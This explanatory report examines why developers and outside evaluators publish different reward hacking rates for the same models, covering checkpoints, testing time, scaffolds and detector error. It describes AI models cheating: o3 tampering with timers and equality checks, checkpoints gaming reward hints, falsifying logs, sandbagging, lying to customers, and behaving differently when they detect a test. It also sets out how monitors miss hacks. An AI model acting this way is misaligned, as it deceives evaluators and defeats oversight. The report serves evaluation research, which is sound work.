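# Why developers and outside evaluators report different reward hacking rates: model checkpoints, testing time and agent scaffolds

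## What is a reward hacking rate, and how can two of them differ for one model?

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, or by using a forbidden method, instead of doing the work. AI developers and outside organisations both publish figures on how often the developers' language models do this. The two groups often test under different conditions, and their figures often disagree.

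One round of testing can produce two accurate but very different reward hacking rates for the same model, as it did for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, asked o3 to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster. In some attempts, o3 patched over the calls to the timing functions so that the clock recorded almost no running time, which made the score implausibly high. According to the report OpenAI published with the model (2025), METR detected successful tampering in 5 of 24 attempts at this task, or about 21%. Across all of its tasks, METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of cases.

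### The parts of a test

Each of those attempts is a *run*, which covers everything an agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the final submission. A *transcript* is the record of the agent's steps in a run. A *task suite* is a fixed collection of tasks on which an evaluator measures a model. The graphics task belongs to RE-Bench, METR's suite for AI research and development. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are *outside evaluators*, organisations that test models developed by others. OpenAI summarised METR's findings in a *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results.

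METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3. A *checkpoint* is a version of a model that the developer saves during training, and a pre-release checkpoint may differ from the model the public receives. The difference is sometimes slight, as with the two checkpoints covered in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*. The near-final checkpoint and the launched one shared a base model and differed by small increments of later training.

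A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software that lets it act in steps, including the control loop that feeds each result back to the model, the standing prompts, the memory, and the retries after a failed action. A *native scaffold* is the developer's own agent product for its model, such as Codex for OpenAI's models or Claude Code for Anthropic's. OpenAI and others call the scaffold a "harness", and the glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes the tools in it. Treating the tools separately is clearer, because an evaluator can change them without changing the control loop. The *tool setup* is what the agent can use and see during a run, such as commands, files, tests, scoring code, and network access. To patch the timer, o3 needed access to the timing calls.

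The *budget* is the limit on the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time or attempts the agent may use in one run. It is separate from the days or weeks an evaluator has for the whole evaluation.

Finally, the *detector* is whatever determines which runs count as hacks. It may be a human reader, a second model instructed to look for cheating, a hidden test, or a mixture of these. A *reward hacking rate* is the share of runs in which the detector found reward hacking, and it is meaningful only for a given task suite and detector. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) carefully reported that the model's *detected* cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated *on its ReAct harness*, a general-purpose scaffold.

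### What counts as a hack

Nobody disputes the o3 case, but evaluators differ in how broadly they define cheating. METR defines cheating on its suite as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no rule and regardless of whether the model should have understood that intent, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator set out to measure. One of NIST's examples is an agent that searches a code repository's history for information about the code's future state, which counts as cheating even if nobody told the agent to stay out of the history.

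*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, built from eleven public datasets, for testing reward hacking detectors. Its categories are even broader and include agreeing with a user's mistaken opinions and padding answers to please a grader.

These choices change the count even when the transcripts stay the same. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for behaviour that threatens the integrity of an evaluation. METR lists 103 unprompted examples of what it calls "generalized reward hacking", meaning attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. Quan and colleagues draw 286 hacking runs from the same dataset because they also count hard-coded answers, and sabotage that METR had told models to commit. Both counts are valid, but the wider definition gives a higher rate even when the model's behaviour is the same.

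The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a developer lets a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. If exploiting a loophole scores well, training makes the model more likely to do it again. A model under evaluation receives no reward, because nobody adjusts it afterwards. What evaluators call reward hacking is therefore presumably a habit the model learned in training. The evidence for this is limited, since NIST says only that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training. If the habit does come from training, more training can strengthen or weaken it, which is why the checkpoint matters.

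### The rate as a formula

Take a single task. Suppose the model truly hacks in a share *p* of its runs. The detector catches a share *s* of those hacks, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest runs. The measured rate on that task is then *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use the same relation for language models that grade other models' answers; medical statisticians use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A suite has many tasks, so the overall figure is a weighted sum:

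measured rate = Σ *w* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The sum runs over the tasks, and *w* is each task's share of all runs. All four quantities can differ from task to task. The true rate *p* is defined for a specific combination of task, checkpoint, scaffold, tool setup and budget, so a model has no single *p*.

An invented example shows how much *w* can do alone. A model hacks 1% of its runs on task A and 30% of its runs on task B, and the detector is perfect (*s* = 1, *f* = 0). One evaluator gives 99% of its runs to task A and 1% to task B:

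0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%

Another evaluator splits its runs 80 to 20:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%

The second figure is more than five times the first, even though the model is the same. METR's overall rate for o3 also depends on the mix of tasks. If the graphics task had made up a fifth of METR's runs, and o3 had still tampered in 5 of every 24 runs of that task, that task alone would have pushed the overall rate above 4%.

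The testing conditions enter the formula at different places.

| Condition | Term | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | *p* | Later training can strengthen or weaken the habit |
| Scaffold | *p*, sometimes *s* | Prompts and retries affect what the model tries; the transcript's format affects what a detector can read |
| Tool setup | *p* | An agent can tamper only with files and scoring code it can reach |
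| Budget | *p*, sometimes *s* | A longer run leaves more room for honest work and for shortcuts, and a longer transcript to search |
| Calendar time for testing | *w*, *s* and *f* | A hurried evaluator may drop tasks and read fewer transcripts |
| Task suite | *w* and *p* | Tasks differ in how easily an agent can exploit them |
| Detector | *s* and *f* | Detectors differ in what they catch and what they flag by mistake |

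METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can both influence the cheating rates it observes. So *p* may differ between two evaluators who run a task under the same name but with slightly different instructions. The number of runs affects how far an observed rate is likely to differ by chance from the value the formula gives, but it is not part of the formula.

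Some published numbers do not fit the formula. METR warns against reading the labels in its MALT dataset as a base rate, even though dividing the 103 examples by the 10,919 transcripts gives just under 1%, close to the o3 figure. METR found hacks partly by looking for anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and it filled other parts of the dataset with runs in which it prompted models to misbehave. The transcripts are useful for testing detectors, but they do not represent any model's ordinary behavior.

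### How the detector changes the figure

Real detectors make many errors, unlike the one in the invented example. METR tested simple prompted monitors, which are language models instructed to classify a transcript, on the part of MALT that people had reviewed. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of benign runs, the best monitors caught between 80% and 90% of the runs that contained reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

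With *s* = 85% and *f* = 5%, the evaluator in the example with the 99-to-1 mix measures 6.0% instead of 1.29%, and the one with the 80-to-20 mix measures 10.4% instead of 6.8%. In the first case, roughly four in five flags are false alarms. When nearly all runs are honest, even a small error rate on those runs can produce more flags than the real hacks do. A published rate of 1% cannot be the raw output of a monitor like this one, because a model that never cheated would score 5%.

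Detectors also differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. Quan and colleagues had six commercially available language models judge about 5,000 responses, using the same instructions and threshold. False alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Hidden tests can be flawed too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark, classes nine of its 154 hard programming problems as ambiguous. In some of these, the official checker accepts only one output although the problem allows several; in others, the test cases contradict the problem statement. An honest program can fail such a test, and a detector that treats the failure as a sign of cheating would flag it.

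Detection also depends on what the detector can read, though the results are mixed. METR found that access to a model's written reasoning made little difference to spotting reward hacking, since a hack usually shows up in the code itself. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, one judge got somewhat worse, another stayed the same, and a third, a small model, got clearly better. An outside evaluator who cannot see the reasoning may therefore be at a disadvantage, but these results give little reason to assume a large one.

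An evaluator that knows *s* and *f* can invert the formula to estimate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*), which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Applied to the 6.0% above, it recovers the true 1.29%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents under pressure to reach a goal stay within the boundaries of their assignment, makes this correction because its model judge flags too much. However, it treats the corrected number as a sensitivity analysis and gives priority to two cruder figures: a lower bound from violations that a program can verify, and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's verdicts.

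That caution seems right, because small errors in the assumed false alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot when hacking rates are low. If the evaluator in the example assumes a false alarm rate of 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected estimate rises from 1.29% to about 2.5%. An evaluator can easily be wrong by more than that if it measured the detector's errors on different material. Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest detectors they could compare across all their sources caught a smaller share of hacks on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long tool-using transcripts, than on the rest. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. They call this an association, since the two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling. Even so, a value of *s* measured on short coding answers is not adequate for long agent runs.

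The other remedy is to have people review the flagged runs. METR had people check every reward hacking transcript before it went into MALT, which brings *f* close to zero. Such review doesn't catch hacks that no search or monitor flagged. MALT contains 8,229 runs that METR presumes benign and nobody has reviewed by hand. METR expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong, although the missed behaviour may include things other than hacking, such as giving up early.

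## Which model, how much time and what setup do outside evaluators get?

A developer can test its own model at any stage of training. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini throughout their training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. It also tried extra training, different scaffolds and different prompts to draw out what the models could do. For GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that must happen before staff use a model internally. Outside evaluators usually start in the last days or weeks before release, and they test whatever versions the developer supplies.

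| Model and date | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Time | Scaffold | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | Access one week before release | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Simple scaffolds | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | GPT-5 Thinking | Access four weeks before release | METR's own | Yes |
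| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint for part of the review | – | METR's own, with Codex as a check | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Early snapshot | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Early checkpoint, then a second one | Access from January 24 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | – | ReAct; OpenAI also supplied a Codex guide | Yes |

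METR tested earlier snapshots of o3 and o4-mini for a short period, using a scaffold unlike the developer's own, which is how outside testing is commonly described. Fourteen months later, METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's reasoning, but it still used a general-purpose scaffold.

### The version tested

METR's o1 results come from an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released, and METR also received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The US and UK government institutes tested o1 before its release too, and they described what they tested only as "a version of" the model in their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

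It is less clear which versions of o3 each outside evaluator tested. METR tested earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI states in its system card that outside assessors, as a group, received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It doesn't specify who tested which. Other assessors may have tested the launch candidates, or METR may have received them too late to repeat its work. Either way, METR's 1% figure comes from earlier checkpoints, while some of the other outside results in the card may come from the launch candidates. One group of testers, who looked for unsafe responses to images, received several checkpoints in turn. OpenAI pooled their results, so those figures don't describe any single version of o3.

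An evaluator can also use more than one checkpoint in a single report. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint to find broken tasks. It then recalculated the model's score without the seven tasks it judged problematic.

METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that, judging by its name, lacked some of the usual safeguards. An outdated checkpoint therefore probably does not explain the cheating METR detected in Sol. However, METR's summary gives only one set of results and does not separate the two versions.

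Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared representative of the final model. It doesn't describe how the institute checked. The confirmation is useful, but it covers broad conclusions and doesn't show that any particular percentage stayed the same.

Developers' figures do not always come from the released model either. Anthropic uses the final snapshot of Opus 4.6 by default, but many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, which is a sensible way to look for the worst case. Readers who compare an outside figure with a developer's therefore need to check which version of the model each figure comes from.

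### How long testing lasts

In April 2025, shortly before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the practice reckless.

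OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further, and OpenAI answered that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on testing for severe risks. In these outlets' accounts, OpenAI didn't dispute that the testing period was shorter but defended it as sufficient.

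The Financial Times story relied on anonymous sources, and many of their complaints concerned tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. It is therefore weak evidence about reward hacking. But METR also had little time in early 2025. It had a week's access to GPT-4.5 before release and worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. METR called the 15 days "a relatively short time", in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected more effort to bring out higher performance.

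The people in the story who had only days included OpenAI's own staff, so time pressure does not affect only outside evaluators. Anthropic's staff also worked "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic thought the risk from this was small for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

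The published periods measure different things, so it is hard to find a trend in them. The 15 days for o3 are the span of METR's work, while the UK institute's three days are working days of testing. For GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the published figure is the interval between METR's first access and the release. That interval grew from one week for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to four weeks for GPT-5 in August. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they count against the claim that outside testing keeps getting shorter.

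Evaluators can't use all of an access period for testing. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on August 1, six days before the date of its public report. METR therefore had roughly three weeks to produce its first findings.

#### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it had too little time. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and a second one on January 26. Anthropic had published its system card and begun correcting it by February 6, so Apollo had at most 13 days between its first access and publication.

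In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, since it might behave differently when it believes its actions have real consequences. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's card, Apollo warned readers not to take its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

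The UK institute finished testing the same model in three working days. It asked a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and had a suite of tasks for comparing the model with two predecessors. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions on those tasks, against about 11% for each predecessor. Apollo and the institute used different tests, and perhaps different snapshots, so their observations do not contradict each other. A few days can be enough to run working tests on a new model, but are much less likely to be enough to build new ones. Neither organisation set out to measure a reward hacking rate.

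#### When the evaluator chooses to be quick

Tests can be short even when the developer's schedule does not limit them. In 2025 METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen after their release, without the companies' involvement. It spent roughly one workday per model on *elicitation*, adjusting prompts and scaffolds to get the best performance from a model. No release date forced METR to stop after a day, but it presumably had other uses for its staff. It would face that trade-off even if developers gave it unlimited access.

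Rules on testing time could help with the developer's side of the problem. In April 2025, The Decoder reported that there were no mandatory global rules for AI safety testing, but that European rules due later that year would require providers to formally evaluate their most powerful models. That requirement alone wouldn't give outside evaluators a set number of days. Outside evaluators still had no uniform rules in autumn 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

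### Scaffolds and reasoning traces

METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds. In May 2026, OpenAI asked outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through its own scaffold, Codex, reasoning that users are likely to rely on it. It also began sharing specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex.

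METR nevertheless compared cheating rates using ReAct. It has a good reason to use its own scaffold, because it compares models from many developers, and if the scaffold also varied, it could not tell whether a difference came from the model or the software around it. OpenAI accepts this reasoning and cites METR's fixed setup, with its small set of reusable scaffolds, as appropriate for comparing systems. METR can also test a model on its native scaffold, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It took its main result from its own scaffold and ran Codex as a check, although infrastructure problems prevented it from using exactly the same tasks.

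The guidance in OpenAI's request covers tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A reward hacking rate is partly a measure of propensity. An evaluator who follows the guidance would therefore check for hacks that inflate a capability score, but would find no recommended scaffold for measuring how often the model hacks.

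Outside evaluators' access to models' reasoning has changed more than the scaffold has. METR had to judge o3 from its outputs, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that detecting reward hacking and sandbagging reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR and Apollo have had reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating. It does not report how many of those cases someone reading only the actions would have missed, though METR's later MALT results suggest few. The traces may help more with sandbagging, where the model's actions can look like honest failure.

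METR also began asking OpenAI questions that testing the finished model could not settle. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true in its assessment. Such assurances give an evaluator useful context, but their value depends on how candid the developer is and how much its staff know.

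METR received the information under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on Sol. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone. It was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

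Evaluators sometimes restrict information too. Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, and saw it fix prices with competitors and lie to customers about refunds. Andon let Anthropic see transcripts only briefly, and only to diagnose this behaviour. Andon presumably wanted to keep the transcripts out of training, since a model trained on them could do well on the test without behaving better elsewhere.

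### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026, outside evaluators continued to test new models before or around release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them partnerships with developers. The newest, dated September 22, 2026, covers Claude Opus 5.5 and was a partnership with Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra is not on the list, but METR may still have tested it, since the list also omits GPT-5.4, which METR evaluated.

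Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a different kind of access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of that month six companies signed a voluntary White House document committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's account of the document mentions no minimum testing period.

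According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators opposed this overlap in an open letter.

In mid-October Anthropic announced much broader terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it cannot veto METR's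 findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

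OpenAI had not reached that point by early October. It said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information.

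In principle, embedded staff could follow a model through training, compare its checkpoints and run it in the developer's own scaffold, which would remove all three of the usual differences between inside and outside tests. But the terms Reuters describes concern risks, incidents and company practices, and don't commit METR or Anthropic to measuring reward hacking rates. Much of the work may be examining documents rather than running models. Earlier in 2026, for example, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion.

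## Does a pre-release checkpoint cheat more than the released model?

An earlier checkpoint can cheat more than the released model, less, or about as much, depending on the training in between. In the best-documented case, METR saw similar reward hacking in an earlier checkpoint of o3 and in the released model. Other tests of o3 show much larger changes over training, but they compare the released model with versions from much earlier in training, and most of them measure deception.

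### How training can raise and lower the rate

After a language model learns from a large body of text, its developer trains it further in several stages. One stage, *capability training*, makes the model better at difficult work through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems with unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right results). Another stage, *safety training*, teaches the model to behave honestly and follow the developer's rules. OpenAI gave o3 a long period of capability training before any safety training, and researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have since studied checkpoints from that period.

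Capability training can directly teach a model to cheat if the scoring has loopholes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, regardless of how it passed, and both models learned to edit the test files.

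Developers try to avoid such holes, but ordinary capability training also appears to increase cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models in which the second came from training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning. It tested them in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a file describing a task was empty, and the model could pass the automatic check by inventing an answer. The second model in each pair cheated more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% across the pairs. The average increase was about 300% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the complicated settings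 to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an even larger difference between two related DeepSeek models tested with the same tasks and scaffold. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from example answers after its initial training, cheated in 0.4% to 0.8% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, cheated in 12% to 16%. The paper does not treat this as a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the models' training also differed in other ways.

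These comparisons cover whole stages of training, whereas a pre-release checkpoint may be only days or weeks from the final model. The comparisons show whether capability training tends to raise or lower the rate, but not how much the rate changes just before release. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether the rate rises smoothly or jumps at certain points.

Safety training can bring the rate down again, as the tests of o3 below suggest, but more capability training may partly undo this. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) mentions in a footnote that safety-trained models reasoned more about the reward process after extra capability training. OpenAI didn't investigate this in depth, and a model can reason about rewards without cheating, so this is only weak evidence that reward hacking itself increases again.

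Studies of other safety behaviour make a rebound more plausible. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on general tasks, with and without safety tasks mixed in. Leaving out the safety tasks lowered one model's final safety score by 13.2 points, but only by 1.4 points for a version that had received safety training earlier. How well safety training lasts therefore seems to depend on how the developer did it.

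The last checkpoint does not always behave best. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% and 7.6% at the ends of two training branches. But a middle stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on that benchmark, though neither final model matched the lowest earlier rate. Unsafe answers are a different problem from reward hacking, but there is no obvious reason to expect reward hacking to change more smoothly.

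The direction of the error therefore depends on when the developer saved the checkpoint. If the developer saved it late in capability training, before most of the safety training, an outside evaluator would probably report too high a rate for the released model. If the developer saved it after safety training but before more capability training, the reported rate could be too low. The label "earlier checkpoint" in a system card could mean either.

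### What METR saw in o3 before and after release

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports detecting reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, and in every run of one RE-Bench task. A footnote says that these figures are for an earlier version of o3 and that METR saw "similar results" on the deployed version, but it gives no figures for the deployed version.

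The released model still cheated. METR took all the examples in its post from that version. In one of them, a scoring program would compare o3's result with the correct answer, and o3 redefined the equality operator so that the comparison always succeeded.

"Similar results" makes it unlikely that cheating largely disappeared between the two versions, but the rate may still have changed moderately, especially where METR had few runs. On the graphics task, METR found tampering in 5 of 24 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 42%. If METR had then found tampering in 10 of 24 runs of the released model, the measured rate would have doubled, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

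A software engineer later repeated METR's most hackable task as a one-week course project. The task is to make a training script run faster while producing nearly the same model weights, and the obvious cheat is to copy the reference weights and skip the training. o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. The engineer identifies the model only as "o3", but someone without special access would presumably have had the released version. The engineer used METR's public version of the task, rebuilt for the open-source evaluation framework Inspect, and warned that results might therefore differ from those in METR's original setup. A language model judged the transcripts, and its accuracy was checked on only a few trial examples beforehand.

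This result supports METR's footnote, but it can't show whether the checkpoint mattered. The earlier version METR tested already cheated in every run, so the released model could not have cheated more often, and ten runs are too few to rule out a true rate as low as about 70%. The setup and the detector also differed from METR's. The wording of the task did matter in this small project. When the engineer added a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only 3 of 10 runs.

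### The same prompts at three points in training

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to isolating the effect of the checkpoint. It compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released. Each model receives a short prompt containing an instruction about which number to output and a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model outputs an odd number when given this hint. All three models receive the same prompts and the task needs almost no skill, so differences in the rate should come from the models' training.

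The late checkpoint consistently gamed more than both the early one and released o3, even when the researchers reworded the instructions, though the wording also had a large effect on the rates. A reader commented below the post that released o3 had scored lower than both checkpoints and asked whether safety training had come in between, which it had.

The researchers tried several ways to rule out simple confusion. As training went on, the model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but it did not follow one in a field called "cost" or "loss", which suggests it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it and followed it. Neither telling the model that using the hint would be misaligned nor warning it that people would read its reasoning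 if it disobeyed reduced its use of the hint to zero. In some of its reasoning, the late checkpoint concluded that the warning was a bluff.

This is good evidence that training changed how readily o3 put a reward ahead of an instruction. It is weaker evidence of how often o3 would cheat on a long programming task, where cheating takes several steps and an honest solution might also score well. The late checkpoint also had no safety training. An outside evaluator who tests a model a few weeks before release will usually get a version much closer to the final one.

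The difference between the early and late checkpoints is also less certain than the toy environment suggests. Højmark and colleagues gave checkpoints from the same training run five other tests of whether they followed a grader's preferences, including an odd-or-even task. Each checkpoint scored higher on two tests, and they tied on the fifth. The researchers think the late checkpoint more often recognised that it was being tested, which made its answers harder to interpret. They concede that the results would look much the same if the late checkpoint were no more inclined to seek reward than the early one.

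They then described the reward in training documents instead of the prompt. They further trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, although it needed the tool to finish.

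The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and in 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early checkpoint did so in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. A second honesty test showed a similar pattern. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks, the effect of the grader's supposed preference also grew, on average, across four checkpoints. The researchers checked whether the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better and concluded that this did not explain the trend. However, these results come from one training run of one model, and the rate of broken promises is evidence about deception, not a reward hacking rate.

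The late checkpoint's behaviour changed by 78 percentage points depending on what it believed about the grader, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint. If the same is true of reward hacking, two evaluators whose tasks give different impressions of how the work is scored could disagree much more about one checkpoint than about another.

A model can also reason more about its grader without successfully cheating more often. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grader as capability training continued, but the rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed in the training tasks stayed very low throughout. OpenAI gives no exact figure. The low rate suggests that a model can learn to think about its grader because this helps it score well honestly, and only later use the same habit to cheat.

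### Larger changes in tests of deception

OpenAI also compared the late capability checkpoint with released o3 on tests that Apollo had helped to design. The tests measure deception and related misbehaviour, so their rates are not comparable with METR's. But they show how much the training between two versions of one model can change the results. OpenAI also tracked "metagaming", its term for reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring that is not part of the prompt's scenario.

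| Test | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour rate: late checkpoint → released o3 | Metagaming rate: late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Falsifying records to avoid penalties | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | Answering badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |
| Impossible Coding Task | Claiming to have finished a task that cannot be done | – | 62.1% → 58.3% |

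An evaluator who had tested only the late checkpoint would have greatly overstated how often the released o3 falsifies records and understated how often it underperforms on purpose. OpenAI describes the second pattern as rare, but because the two errors are in opposite directions, no single correction factor could convert a checkpoint's results into the released model's.

The third test is the most similar to reward hacking, since the model can get credit for work it hasn't done. OpenAI reports only the metagaming rate for this test, and it barely changed. The rate of false claims of success may still have changed, because metagaming and misbehaviour don't always change together. In another of these tests, metagaming increased while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started.

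Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards, which describe related changes in its own models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. These findings make it less likely that o3 was unusual, though none of them is a reward hacking rate.

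### Did safety training remove the habit or hide it?

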